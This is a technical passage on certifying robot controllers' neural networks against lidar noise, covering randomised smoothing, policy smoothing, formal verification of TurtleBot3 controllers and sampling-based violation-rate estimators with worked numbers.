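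While driving, the robot can only take a vote over a limited number of copies, but the certificate applies to a vote over infinitely many. Near the edge of the certified ball, the winner's probability is barely above one half, so a small sample could easily give the wrong winner. Cohen and colleagues let the program abstain when the vote is too close. On ImageNet, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. If the robot must always act, the engineer can use a smaller radius instead. Requiring the winner's probability to be at least 0.7 after the error shortens the example's radius from 23.3 to 18.0 cm, and a vote over 100 copies then goes wrong less than once in 10,000.

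At 99.9% confidence, each scan has up to a 0.1% chance of receiving a radius that is too large. To be 99.9% confident that 100 certificates are all correct, the engineer can allow each one only a 0.001% chance of error. With 10,000 unanimous copies, this stricter limit reduces the radius from 32.0 to 30.5 cm.

### Two uses of the same probability

In randomised smoothing, the engineer adds the Gaussian noise. The sensor's own errors can follow any distribution, including a constant bias, as long as the combined error in a scan stays below R.

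If the sensor's errors follow the same Gaussian around the true distances, the original network, run once on each real scan, picks the majority action with probability at least p, without needing a radius or a vote. At p = 0.99 and nine scans a second, that still allows a command other than the majority action every 11 seconds on average. Real errors are also unlikely to match a Gaussian with σ = 0.1 m, since the Hokuyo UTM-30LX mentioned earlier had a scatter of only 5.7 mm. Setting σ to 5.7 mm would shrink the certified box for 24 readings to 2.7 mm.

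For this direct use, the engineer can sample from any noise model, including the four-part beam model with its dropouts, but the resulting probability is only as accurate as that noise model.

Sensors whose beams differ in accuracy may need a region with unequal sides. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes an asymmetric variant of smoothing that certifies such regions. If reading i receives noise with standard deviation σᵢ, the majority action survives every error δ for which

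(δ₁/σ₁)² + … + (δₙ/σₙ)² < (Φ⁻¹(p))²

Each σᵢ must stay fixed. If the program set it in proportion to the measured distance, a sensor error would change the added noise as well, and the formula would no longer apply.

### When later scans depend on earlier actions

An engineer cannot apply the smoothing theorem to a whole drive by treating it as one long scan, because the theorem assumes that the error is the same for every noisy copy of the scan. During a drive, the error in one scan can depend on the noise in an earlier one. For example, noise in the first scan may make a robot turn left and face a pane of glass that it would not have faced after turning right, which changes the error in the second scan.

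If every scan along a run tolerates the error, no action changes, and the robot follows the same path as long as its surroundings always respond in the same way. Certificates for single decisions can then be combined to cover the whole run, but a single uncertified scan breaks this argument. The chance of at least one false certificate also grows over a drive. If each certificate has a 0.1% chance of error, 1,000 of them can include one false certificate on average.

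Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, certify the outcome of the whole run and let individual actions change. The robot adds Gaussian noise to each scan once and acts on the result, without a vote. Suppose it succeeds with probability at least p when the sensor is perfect, where success might mean reaching the target without a collision. With sensor errors, it still succeeds with probability at least

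Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

where B² is the sum of the squared errors over all readings in all scans. The errors may depend on everything that has happened so far, so the formula covers the pane of glass.

In the proof, the budget B does the most harm when it is all used on one reading in the first scan. Kumar and colleagues construct an environment in which this worst case occurs, so nobody can improve the formula without assuming something about the robot's surroundings. A real drive rarely depends so heavily on one reading.

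The longer the drive, the smaller each reading's share of the budget. With σ = 0.1 m and p = 0.99, a budget of B = 10.4 cm keeps the success probability above 0.90. Spread evenly over the 24 readings of a single scan, this budget allows 2.1 cm per reading. Spread evenly over a minute of driving at nine scans a second, it allows 0.9 mm per reading.

Kumar and colleagues found the same weakness in the video game Pong, where their certificates did not scale to a full game. Their certificates were useful for a single point of Pong and for CartPole, the pole-balancing task. In both, the smoothed controller's guaranteed average was higher than an ordinary controller's average under an actual attack. None of their four tasks used range readings.

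For rewards other than success or failure, they play 10,000 episodes, estimate how often the total reward falls below each possible value, and apply the same formula to those frequencies to get a lower bound on the average reward. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) instead finds such a bound directly by optimisation.

### Bounding rewards with CROP

*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) certifies both single actions and total rewards for controllers whose scores estimate future reward, such as DDQN. For a single action, it averages each score over the noisy copies instead of counting votes. It limits the scores to a fixed range, rescales them to between 0 and 1, and uses the two highest averages in place of p₁ and p₂ in the formula.

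The certified L2 radius depends on the range chosen for the scores. If the scores run from 0 to 10 and the two highest averages are 8 and 5, the radius at σ = 0.1 m is 4.2 cm. If the range is 0 to 100, the same averages give a radius of only 1.2 cm.

For a run of H scans, each with an L2 error of at most ε, CROP offers two bounds based on noisy runs with a perfect sensor. One subtracts a penalty from their average reward:

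penalty = (J_max − J_min) · √(2/π) · ε√H / σ

where J_max and J_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards. With 100 scans, ε = 1 cm and σ = 0.1 m, the penalty is 80% of the whole reward range, so the bound is nearly useless.

The other bound uses percentiles. The reward at percentile q under sensor errors is at least the reward at percentile

Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − ε√H / σ)

of the noisy runs with a perfect sensor. In the same example, the median reward with errors is at least the 16th percentile without them. The formula is the same as Kumar and colleagues', with B = ε√H. CROP's derivation treats the errors as a fixed sequence, whereas theirs also covers errors that depend on earlier actions.

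A third method in CROP searches through possible runs. At each scan, it finds which actions an error of size ε could produce, follows each one in a simulator, and repeats. The lowest reward on any branch is the bound. This bound applies to every run rather than to the average, although each branch still relies on sampled estimates. The simulator must respond identically each time, which rules out random wheel slip. The number of branches can also grow exponentially with the number of scans. Ten scans with two possible actions each give up to 1,024 runs.

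Wu and colleagues tested nine training methods on the video games Pong and Freeway, on CartPole, and on a simulated highway. On Freeway, the search often produced a bound equal to the reward under an actual attack, so no tighter bound was possible. On Pong, it gave a nonzero bound only for small errors and little added noise.

### Sampling inside a verifier

Linear relaxation, described earlier, needs a lower and an upper limit for every hidden unit, and loose limits weaken the final bound. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) introduces PT-LiRPA, which estimates tighter limits from sampled inputs. The samples can miss extreme values, so the proof is probabilistic.

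Statistical tolerance limits bound the fraction of possible values that fall outside the range of a random sample. For example, with 99.9% confidence, at most 0.7% of possible values exceed the largest of 1,000 independent samples. PT-LiRPA also bounds the error that these missed values can cause. Its developers report that it can help on queries where formal verifiers fail, with only a very small loss of confidence. ε-ProVe, a method for whole regions of sensor space, uses the same kind of statistics.

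As a simplified example of what sampling can miss, suppose a hidden unit adds up 24 readings, each of which can be off by up to ε. The sum can be off by 24ε, but if the errors are independent and uniform, 1,000 samples typically reach only about 9ε. This narrower range is reasonable for jitter, but a bias that makes every reading too long by ε puts the sum off by the full 24ε.

Marzari and colleagues describe PT-LiRPA as needing no specific noise model, unlike randomised smoothing, and the engineer doesn't have to know how the sensor's errors are distributed. But the missed 0.7% is a share of the inputs the program samples, and a biased sensor might produce scans from that share all the time.

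### Counting failed episodes

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often entire runs fail, without analysing the controller's internals. An episode counts as failed if the robot misses its goal or exceeds a limit on unsafe behaviour. From 10,000 simulated episodes for each noise setting, the method computes a Clopper-Pearson bound, an upper limit on the true failure rate that is valid for any number of episodes. A setting passes if its bound is at most 5%. The 90% confidence level applies to all the settings in a test grid together.

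For a single setting, 45 episodes without a failure are enough to certify a failure rate of at most 5% at 90% confidence. If 100 episodes fail, certifying the same rate takes 2,275 episodes in total. Certifying a rate of at most 0.1% at the same confidence takes at least 2,302 episodes, all of them successful.

The controllers in the experiments output continuous commands, but the method works equally well when a controller chooses from a short list of actions. The table gives results for a simulated robot that must reach a goal, and whose controller was trained with a penalty for unsafe behaviour.

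| Noise on the controller's inputs | Failed episodes | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.87% | 3.28% | Pass |
| Uniform, level 0.05 | 25.23% | 26.24% | Fail |
| Gaussian, level 0.05 | 38.89% | 40.01% | Fail |
| Bounded attack, level 0.06 | 2.86% | 3.26% | Pass |

The result depends strongly on the assumed noise, as the difference between the uniform and Gaussian rows shows. Neither bound applies to a sensor with a different error distribution. An engineer could add dropouts, glass or a drifting bias to the simulator and count failures in the same way, but the resulting bound would apply only to that simulation.

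The attack row is harder to explain. GS and colleagues describe the attack as adversarial and limit each input's error to 0.06. If both levels use the same scale, the box of errors allowed to the attack contains all the uniform errors at level 0.05, so the worst error in the box must be at least as harmful as the uniform noise. Yet the attack barely changed the failure rate. Either the attack was weak or the scales differ. Either way, the 3.26% bounds the failure rate only under that attack, not under every error in the box.

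## Proving safety over whole regions of sensor readings

A region property, such as "never drive forward when the front reading is below d and a side is free", requires no nominal scan or noise distribution. A single proof of the property covers every room that could produce a scan in the region.

### Writing the rule as a box

A verifier usually takes the region as one interval per input. Amir and colleagues used this form for their rule against driving into an obstacle straight ahead. Their TurtleBot3 controller caps its readings at 1 m, so their numbers are also distances in metres.

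| Input | Interval |
|---|---|
| Front reading | 0.135 to 0.185 |
| Each of the other six readings | 0.2 to 1 |
| Target angle | 0 to 1 (any direction) |
| Target distance | 0.2 to 1 |

A scan in this box is a counterexample if FORWARD scores higher than both LEFT and RIGHT. The limits come from the robot's size. Its lidar sits in the middle of the body, so an obstacle 13.5 cm away is touching the robot. One FORWARD step covers 5 cm, so the front distance must be at least 18.5 cm to leave 13.5 cm after the step. The 20 cm limit on the other readings leaves room to turn. Two further boxes place the obstacle 30° to the left or right of the front beam.

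A single box can't express "or", so the condition "a side is free" needs two boxes, one in which the left is free and one in which the right is free. The controller has to pass both.

The boxes that Amir and colleagues chose require every reading away from the obstacle to be at least 20 cm, which excludes some ordinary scenes. A flat wall 15 cm straight ahead gives readings of about 17 cm on the two beams beside the front one, so the scan lies outside all three boxes. A controller could pass all three checks, step forward from 19 cm to 14 cm and then drive into the wall. An engineer could include this wall by calling a side free whenever the beam pointing straight left or straight right reads at least 20 cm, and letting the other five readings take any value. This makes the boxes larger, so the checks are harder for a controller to pass.

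### The study of 780 TurtleBot3 controllers

Amir and colleagues trained 260 controllers with each of three algorithms, saving one at each of five stages of training for each of 52 random seeds. They used the verifier Marabou to check all 780 against three collision properties and three loop properties. In a loop, the robot keeps turning on the spot and never reaches its target. Each of the 4,680 queries had a limit of 12 hours and 2 GB of memory. The table gives the number of controllers that violated each property, out of those for which Marabou returned an answer.

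| Property | DDQN | Reinforce | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision, obstacle ahead | 248 of 260 | 254 of 260 | 197 of 260 |
| Collision, obstacle ahead-left | 259 of 260 | 255 of 260 | 196 of 260 |
| Collision, obstacle ahead-right | 258 of 260 | 252 of 260 | 207 of 260 |
| Alternating right and left turns | 260 of 260 | 145 of 260 | 214 of 259 |
| Full circle of left turns | 56 of 133 | 5 of 190 | 26 of 224 |
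| Full circle of right turns | 56 of 117 | 120 of 217 | 30 of 228 |

Of the 780 controllers, 752 violated at least one collision property, including all 260 trained with DDQN, and 778 violated at least one of the six properties. The only two that satisfied all six were trained with PPO. All 780 had reached their targets in at least 96% of training runs, so success rate was no reason to prefer those two.

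The collision queries usually finished within seconds, the alternating-loop queries within minutes, and the full-circle queries within a few hours. About 9.6% of all queries timed out, all of them full-circle queries, which left nearly 30% of the full-circle queries unresolved.

Passing the collision check does not prove that a controller obeys the rule "never drive forward". Amir and colleagues counted a violation only if FORWARD outscored every other action by more than a set amount, which they call slack. Because the three algorithms' scores have different scales, they set each algorithm's slack at the 75th percentile of the margins they observed in 100 episodes, which gave 0.042 for DDQN, 1.904 for Reinforce and 4.821 for PPO. A controller that passed might therefore still choose FORWARD by a smaller margin, and most margins in ordinary driving were smaller. Setting the slack to zero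 would test the full rule.

The gradient search described earlier started once from the centre of each box and took 40 steps. It missed a third of the collision violations overall, but the share varied widely between algorithms:

| Algorithm | Found by gradient search | Found by Marabou |
|---|---|---|
| DDQN | 405 | 765 |
| Reinforce | 671 | 761 |
| PPO | 345 | 600 |
| Total | 1,421 | 2,126 |

Marabou found almost the same number of violations in DDQN controllers as in Reinforce controllers, but someone who relied on the gradient search would conclude that the DDQN controllers are much safer. Running the search from more starting points would probably have narrowed the gap.

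Further training sometimes made a controller violate a property it had previously satisfied. Amir and colleagues found 21 cases for DDQN, 10 for Reinforce and one for PPO in which a controller passed a full-circle check at one stage but a later version from the same seed failed it. An engineer therefore has to repeat the proofs after any retraining.

The researchers also validated their results on a physical TurtleBot3, so at least some of the counterexamples correspond to scenes that a real room can produce. They did not measure a radius around scans recorded by a robot. A failed collision check means that at least one scan in a large box produces FORWARD, but the robot may never encounter that scan. Even if the check passes, a millimetre of noise might still change LEFT to RIGHT.

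### Following turns with a sliding window

To find a loop, a verifier has to follow the controller through several decisions. The next scan normally depends on the surroundings, which the controller has no map of. Amir and colleagues solved this by setting the angle between neighbouring beams equal to the angle of one turn, 30°. If the seven readings from left to right are

(l₁, l₂, …, l₇)

then after a right turn they are

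(l₂, l₃, …, l₇, l₈)

Only l₈ is new. The target's distance stays the same and its angle shifts by a twelfth of a full turn.

To check for an alternating loop, the verifier joins two copies of the network and searches for a scan on which the first copy picks RIGHT and the second, given the scan after that turn, picks LEFT. The left turn restores the original scan, so a controller without memory or randomness repeats the two turns forever.

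A full circle takes 12 turns, so the query for a full circle joins 12 copies of the network that must all pick the same turn. The sliding window reduces the number of separate range readings from 84 to 12, which shrinks the search considerably. The 12 copies still contain 384 ReLU units, compared with 32 for a collision query. This probably explains most of the difference in running time.

These queries assume that every turn is exactly 30° and that the sensor always returns the same reading for the same surface. On a real robot, each scan is slightly different, so the robot stays in a loop only if the noisy scans also lead to the same turns, which the queries do not check. Noise can also cause the alternation described earlier in a controller that has no exact loop.

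### Widening the region for noise

As noted earlier, the region has to cover reported distances, not just true ones. If a reading may be too long by up to δ, enforcing the rule up to a true distance d requires a proof for all front readings up to d + δ. For the free side, errors in the other direction matter, because a side with 20 cm of space may read only 20 cm − δ. In general, an interval of true distances from a to b becomes an interval of readings from

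a − δ to b + δ

The widened box contains exactly the scans that the sensor could report if each reading can err independently by up to δ and the engineer clips the intervals to the sensor's limits.

The TurtleBot3's original lidar may be off by 1.5 cm at short range. Allowing for this error widens the front interval from 13.5–18.5 cm to 12–20 cm and lowers the minimum for the other readings from 20 cm to 18.5 cm.

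A robot that drives continuously also needs room to stop. Suppose it travels at 0.6 m/s and brakes at 1.2 m/s², its lidar is 10 cm behind its front edge, and up to 0.2 seconds pass between one scan and the moment the brakes respond to the next. The shortest safe distance is

d = 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.6² / (2 × 1.2) = 0.37 m

With a sensor error of up to 3 cm, the controller must not choose FORWARD at any front reading up to 40 cm. If the engineer proves the rule only up to 37 cm, the sensor could read just over 37 cm for a wall just over 34 cm away, and the robot could keep going and hit the wall at about 0.27 m/s. Halving the speed reduces d to about 20 cm, so driving more slowly can help far more than buying a better sensor.

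For example, the two-reading network from the section on certified bounds scores FORWARD as ReLU(f + l − 1) + ReLU(f − l) and TURN as 0.6, where f is the front reading and l the left reading, both between 0 and 1 m. FORWARD never outscores TURN when f is below 60 cm, so the network meets the 40 cm requirement. With d = 37 cm, it could tolerate any sensor error below 23 cm.

Amir and colleagues searched for the same kind of limit on the two controllers that passed all six checks by repeating a query with different front distances between 18 cm and 1 m. One controller never drove forward when the obstacle was closer than 88 cm, while the other could do so from slightly over 42 cm. They used these distances to measure how cautious each controller was, but they also indicate noise tolerance. If an obstacle is 18.5 cm away, the second controller's front reading could be 23 cm too long without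 making it drive forward, as long as the other readings stay within the query's intervals.

If a dropout in the front reading is reported as maximum range, widening the box to cover it would also include readings from open floor, which causes the same conflict as the thin post described earlier.

### Measuring how much of a region fails

If the engineer raises the limit to 80 cm, the two-reading network breaks the rule in two corners of the region. FORWARD wins there when the front reading is between 60 and 80 cm and the left reading is either below f − 0.6 or above 1.6 − f. Each corner is a triangle with an area of 0.02, and the whole region has an area of 0.8. The violation rate is

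volume of the violating scans / volume of the region = 0.04 / 0.8 = 5%

Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli introduced this measure and a program called ProVe in *Formal Verification of Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Tasks in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that broad rules such as "never turn left if there is an obstacle close to the left" rarely hold for every sensor reading they cover, so a yes-or-no answer is little help in choosing between controllers.

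ProVe repeatedly halves the region and applies interval propagation to each piece. If one action's highest possible score is below another action's lowest, the controller never picks the first action in that piece. The program keeps splitting undecided pieces down to a chosen precision. For a TurtleBot3 with 11 range readings, Corsi and colleagues used the precision of the lidar. The pieces are independent, so a graphics card can process many at once. On 15 standard properties of the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, ProVe took 1,163 seconds in total and an earlier verifier, Neurify, took 25,527, although Neurify was faster on four of them. (Readers of the study should note that it uses SAT for a property that holds, the reverse of the usual convention.)

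To test whether the violation rate predicts real failures, they compared six aircraft networks that had all reached the maximum reward and so could not be distinguished by reward alone. They estimated collisions by comparing each network's choices with the correct actions in a set of dangerous situations. As the violation rate fell from about 50% to about 5%, estimated collisions fell from 14.21% to 0.72%. Six networks on one aircraft task are limited evidence that the same relationship holds for a lidar robot.

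### Why exact counting is hard

Sensors and computers have finite precision, so a region contains a finite number of distinct scans. Computing the violation rate exactly requires counting the scans that violate the rule. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) proved in *The #DNN-Verification Problem* that this counting problem is #P-complete. Problems in the class #P involve counting solutions, rather than just deciding whether one exists, as in NP.

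The proof translates logical formulas into ReLU networks, much as described earlier. Each way of making the formula true corresponds to exactly one violating input. For instance, the clause "p or q or s" is true for seven of the eight combinations of true and false, so its network has seven violating inputs. A fast way to count violating inputs would therefore also be a fast way to count the solutions of any such formula, and nobody knows one. This makes counting violating inputs #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in #P.

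An exact counter runs one query on each piece of the region to find a scan that violates the rule and another to find a scan that obeys it. If both exist, the counter halves the piece and repeats both queries on each half. This took three to four hours on networks with only two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 units. With five inputs, it had not finished after 24 hours, and the TurtleBot3 controller has nine inputs.

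CountingProVe, from the same study, instead counts the violating inputs exactly in one small piece of the region and scales up the result. It samples violating inputs, cuts the region so that about half of the samples lie on each side, keeps one side at random, and repeats until the remaining piece is small enough to count. The scaled-up count is correct on average. CountingProVe lowers it by about 1.4% and takes the smallest result from 350 repetitions, which gives a lower bound with over 99% confidence. Repeating the procedure for inputs that obey the rule gives an upper bound. For one two-input network, the bounds on the violation rate were 19.7% and 22.6% after 42 minutes, and the exact rate was 20.78%.

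Random sampling is much faster if the engineer only needs an estimate of the violation rate. CountingProVe took four hours to place the rate for one ACAS Xu network between 2.35% and 5.22%. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023), a later study by much the same group, reports an estimate of 2.65% for the same network and property, obtained from a million random inputs in half a second. The standard error of that estimate is below 0.02 percentage points.

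### Enclosing the safe scans

Sampling the whole region estimates the violation rate but doesn't show where the controller is safe. The later study introduces ε-ProVe, which returns a list of boxes that are almost entirely safe. The program draws n random scans from a box. It records the box as safe if the controller satisfies the rule on every scan, and as unsafe if it violates the rule on every scan. Otherwise it splits the box and samples each part, until the parts reach a minimum size.

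Suppose more than a share 1 − R of a box violates the rule. The probability that n random scans all miss the violations is then less than Rⁿ. For a confidence of α that the limit holds in all m boxes at once, the program needs

n ≥ ln(1 − α^(1/m)) / ln R

With R = 99.5% and α = 99.9%, this means 1,379 samples for one box and about 3,200 per box for 10,000 boxes. Marzari and colleagues used 3,500. Doubling the number of boxes adds only about 140 samples to each, so an engineer can reasonably set m to the number of boxes the program tests, which is more cautious than counting only those it returns.

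ε-ProVe was tested on networks that steer a robot without a map, each with 22 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 units and five actions. The safety rule forbade unsafe actions in dangerous situations, such as when an obstacle was in front of the robot. For one network, ε-ProVe took about a minute to return 545 safe boxes that covered 64.72% of the input region. The safe share estimated by random sampling was 67.59%. For another network, every sample was safe, and ε-ProVe returned the whole region as a single box. VeriNet, a conventional verifier, then confirmed that this region contained no violations.

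On a two-input network, an exact method checked all 252 boxes that ε-ProVe had labelled safe. Only two contained violations, which filled less than 0.05% of each box. The guarantee allowed up to 0.5% (the study's supplement misprints this as 0.05%).

An error share of 0.5% is less reassuring with many inputs. In a box with seven inputs, a smaller box that spans 47% of every interval fills only 0.5% of the volume. With 22 inputs, a smaller box that fills the same share can span 79% of every interval. The guarantee then permits violations across most of every input's range, as long as they occur only when all the inputs are inside the smaller box at once.

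ε-ProVe also guarantees how much of the safe volume it finds. If the safe set consists of boxes whose sides are all at least k times the minimum size, the program finds at least a share

((k − 2) / k)^d

of the volume, where d is the number of inputs. With k = 10, this is 64% for two inputs but less than 1% for 22. The steering networks did far better than this worst case, with coverage of about 95% of the estimated safe volume.

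### Comparing the enumeration methods

Repeated splitting can produce so many small boxes that ε-ProVe runs out of memory. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025) presents RF-ProVe, which is designed to return fewer boxes. It trains many decision trees on random inputs that the network has labelled, and each tree divides the region into boxes differently. RF-ProVe selects the boxes that appear to contain only wanted inputs. If a box has too few samples to support the guarantee, RF-ProVe draws more from it and discards the box if any new sample is not a wanted input. The remaining boxes may overlap.

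The 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues compares both programs with PREMAP, which uses linear relaxation to verify each region it returns. In this comparison, the methods searched for the unsafe inputs. Coverage is the share of the unsafe volume that a method found, and error is the share of the returned volume that was safe.

| Task | Method | Coverage | Error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS (vertical aircraft collision avoidance) | Exact | 100% | 0% | 6,352.21 s |
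| VCAS | PREMAP | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
| VCAS | ε-ProVe | 90.48% | 0.02% | 0.65 s |
| VCAS | RF-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |
| CartPole | PREMAP | 75.5% | 0% | 32.37 s |
| CartPole | ε-ProVe | 76.47% | 0.27% | 2 s |
| CartPole | RF-ProVe | 76.8% | 0.3% | 4.5 s |
| LunarLander | PREMAP | 75.1% | 0% | 85.42 s |
| LunarLander | ε-ProVe | 76.51% | 0.5% | 12.2 s |
| LunarLander | RF-ProVe | 75.63% | 0.3% | 59 s |
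| Dubin's rejoin | PREMAP | 78.7% | 0% | 656.47 s |
| Dubin's rejoin | ε-ProVe | 85.02% | 0.3% | 260.23 s |
| Dubin's rejoin | RF-ProVe | 90.08% | 0.3% | 66 s |

The sampling methods were faster than PREMAP on every task, but with an error of at most 0.5%. RF-ProVe had the clearest advantage on Dubin's rejoin, where it found more of the unsafe volume in a quarter of ε-ProVe's time, but it was slower than ε-ProVe on CartPole and LunarLander. As in the survey's other comparison, none of the tasks uses range readings.

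Incomplete coverage matters more when the list contains unsafe scans. If the list covers 76% of the unsafe volume, a robot that avoids only the listed scans can still make the forbidden choice in the other 24%. If the list contains safe scans instead, incomplete coverage only makes the robot more cautious than necessary.

### Volume is not probability

*The #DNN-Verification Problem* interprets the violation rate as a probability when inputs are drawn uniformly from the region. A driving robot's scans are not drawn uniformly, so the rate is not in general an upper bound on the probability of failure. Corsi and colleagues describe it as one, but their evidence comes from CartPole, where 10,000 episodes rarely visited the states in which the controller broke the rule.

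The two-reading network has a violation rate of 5% for the 80 cm rule. When the robot drives along a corridor with the wall 15 cm to its left, it breaks the rule every time it approaches an obstacle, because the network outputs FORWARD at front readings between 75 and 80 cm. It never breaks the rule when the wall is 50 cm to its left.

With more beams, the difference can be much larger. When a TurtleBot3 faces one long flat wall, the wall's distance and angle determine all seven range readings. The scans from all such walls therefore form a two-dimensional surface in a seven-dimensional space. That surface has no volume, so a controller could fail on all of these scans and still have a violation rate close to zero.

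An engineer can estimate how often the robot would break the rule by recording scans during representative drives and counting the violations among the scans that fall in the region. The estimate depends on the rooms and routes in the recordings.

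## Comparing the certified bound with the sensor's noise

On the LDS-01, the TurtleBot3's original lidar, a certified radius of 0.01 corresponds to 3.5 cm if the program divides every reading by the sensor's maximum range. The manufacturer gives error limits of 1.5 cm for distances below half a metre and 5% of the distance beyond that, so the certificate covers the sensor's error on surfaces up to 70 cm away. If one beam hits a wall 2 m away, its reading may be off by 10 cm, which exceeds the certified 3.5 cm.

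To compare the two, the engineer converts epsilon to metres and works out an error limit eᵢ for each reading at its distance in the scan. For randomised smoothing, the engineer also divides the radius by √n to convert it to a box. A better test is to certify a box scaled to the sensor's error limits, by searching for the largest factor t that can multiply every eᵢ without changing the action. At t = 1, this box allows 10 cm of error for the distant wall but only 1.5 cm for a nearby obstacle. If the largest t is at least 1, the certificate covers the error stated in the datasheet. If it is 1.4, the errors could be 40% larger than stated without changing the action.

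### How often a scan leaves the box

Measured scatter is usually reported as a standard deviation σ rather than a limit, and Gaussian errors have no maximum, so the engineer needs to know how often at least one reading falls outside the box. If each reading stays within k standard deviations with probability p and the errors are independent, all n readings stay within k standard deviations with probability pⁿ.

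The table applies this to 7, 24 and 541 readings. A scan of 24 readings is realistic for a steering network, since *ROVER* (2025) trains a TurtleBot3 controller that takes 24 lidar readings and picks one of five turning speeds.

| Half-width of the box | All 7 readings inside | All 24 inside | All 541 inside | 24-reading scans outside, per hour at 10 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2σ | 72% | 33% | Almost never | 24,200 |
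| 3σ | 98.1% | 94% | 23% | 2,260 |
| 4σ | 99.96% | 99.85% | 96.6% | 55 |
| 5σ | 99.9996% | 99.999% | 99.97% | 0.5 |

A box with a half-width of two standard deviations (2σ) contains 95% of single readings but only a third of 24-reading scans. Because a Gaussian has thin tails, the number of scans that fall outside the box drops quickly as it widens. With 24 readings, a half-width of 4.9σ reduces that number to one an hour, and 541 readings require about 5.4σ for the same rate. For the Hokuyo UTM-30LX, which has a measured scatter of 5.7 mm, 4.9σ is 2.8 cm.

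Those last rows depend on the tails of the error distribution, which few experiments measure. At four standard deviations, the formula predicts one bad reading in about 16,000, and a curve that fits a few hundred readings well can easily be wrong that far out. The engineer can check by keeping the robot still for an hour while the sensor scans at 10 Hz, then counting how many of the 36,000 scans fall outside the box. If none do, and the errors are independent from scan to scan, the true rate is below three an hour with 95% confidence.

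The table also assumes that the box is centred on an error-free scan. If the nominal scan is itself a recording, it has its own jitter, and the difference between two scans has a standard deviation of √2 · σ. About 11% of later scans of the same scene then fall outside a box of 4σ around a randomly chosen recording, instead of 0.15%. Averaging many scans of a still scene before certifying removes most of this increase.

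### Shared errors and constant bias

If all 24 readings had exactly the same error, 95% of scans would stay inside a box of two standard deviations, compared with 33% if the errors were independent. Scans therefore leave the box less often when errors are correlated in this way. But when a scan does leave, every reading is wrong in the same direction, which may be much worse for the controller than one stray reading.

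A constant bias uses up part of the certified radius, leaving less for jitter. The UTM-30LX that Mirdanies and Saputra measured read 21.9 mm too long on average. If the certified box is centered on the true distances, a radius of 4 cm leaves 18.1 mm for jitter on the long side, or about 3.2σ. About 1.8% of scans then fall outside the box, or some 640 an hour at 10 Hz. Subtracting the bias from each reading leaves the full 4 cm for jitter, about 7σ, and jitter then almost never moves a scan outside the box.

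When the bound is certified around a recorded scan, the same bias affects that scan and the one compared with it, so it cancels out. The certificate is then easier to obtain but guarantees less, because it shows only that the robot keeps the command it chose on the biased scan, which might be wrong for the true distances.

Errors can also persist from one scan to the next. The figure of 55 exits an hour assumes that the noise in each scan is independent. If a sensor drifts as it warms up, its errors might stay inside the box all morning and then fall outside it for ten minutes straight. The hourly average could be similar, but the robot would receive thousands of bad scans in a row.

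### Why leaving the box need not change the command

Most scans outside the box may be harmless, because the radius depends on the worst combination of errors and random jitter rarely produces it.

A simplified case shows how large the difference can be. Near the nominal scan, if no ReLU unit switches, the winning action's lead over a rival is a linear function of the readings. Suppose an error of e metres in any of 24 readings can reduce the lead by at most c·e. The worst scan in a box of half-width ε reduces it by 24cε. Independent errors with standard deviation σ partly cancel, so their combined effect has a standard deviation of only √24 · cσ, or about 4.9cσ.

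If the true radius equals one standard deviation, the lead is 24cσ. At 10 Hz, more than 99.9% of scans leave the box, yet jitter would change the command only about once in 58 hours. If the lead depends on the front reading alone and the true radius is 4σ, the command changes about once an hour, although 55 scans an hour leave the box. A shared error doesn't cancel, and if it lowers the lead on every beam, it changes the command as soon as it reaches the true radius. The box therefore describes bias realistically but greatly overstates the effect of jitter.

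Image classifiers show a similar difference between worst-case and random-noise radii. For networks that classify handwritten digits, *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples* (2020) certifies random-noise radii up to nearly 50 times as large as those from PROVEN, an earlier probabilistic method whose radii stay close to the worst-case ones. An engineer whose certified worst-case radius is slightly too small can use this kind of calculation to check whether the shortfall matters, provided the sensor's errors are random and the engineer knows their distribution.

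### Counting dropouts separately

No useful ε covers a reading that jumps to zero or to maximum range, so the engineer has to count dropouts apart from jitter. If each reading drops out with a probability of 0.1%, independently of the others, then

1 − 0.999²⁴ = 2.4%

of 24-reading scans contain at least one dropout. At 10 Hz that is about 850 scans an hour, or one every four seconds, compared with 55 an hour from jitter in a box of 4σ. Widening the box from 4σ to 5σ would do almost nothing for this robot.

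The set described earlier, in which up to k readings may take any value, suits this case. With k = 1, it misses scans with two or more dropouts, which occur about ten times an hour. With k = 2, it misses about one scan every 14 hours but requires checking 276 boxes instead of 24. Both rates assume that dropouts are independent, which is often untrue of those caused by reflections.

Ivanov and colleagues saw the effect of such failures on their racing car, which steers continuously from lidar readings in a hallway. They tested 12 networks that each used 21 readings. Some of the networks had passed a formal safety check that assumed an error-free lidar. With most reflective surfaces covered, 109 of 120 runs were safe, but the number fell to 76 when the surfaces were uncovered. One verified network was safe in nine of ten runs with the surfaces covered and in none of ten with them uncovered.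 In simulation, the same network was safe in only 24% of runs when five readings around the corner were removed.

The choice of failure model also affects which controller looks best. *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2022) compares lidar controllers on simulated scans, on scans with dropped rays, and on scans from a generative network. All the controllers were generally safe on the plain simulated scans. One did very well with dropped rays, except in its worst runs, but did much worse than its rivals on the generated scans. An engineer who measures only the average dropout rate may therefore choose the wrong controller.

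### Published values of epsilon

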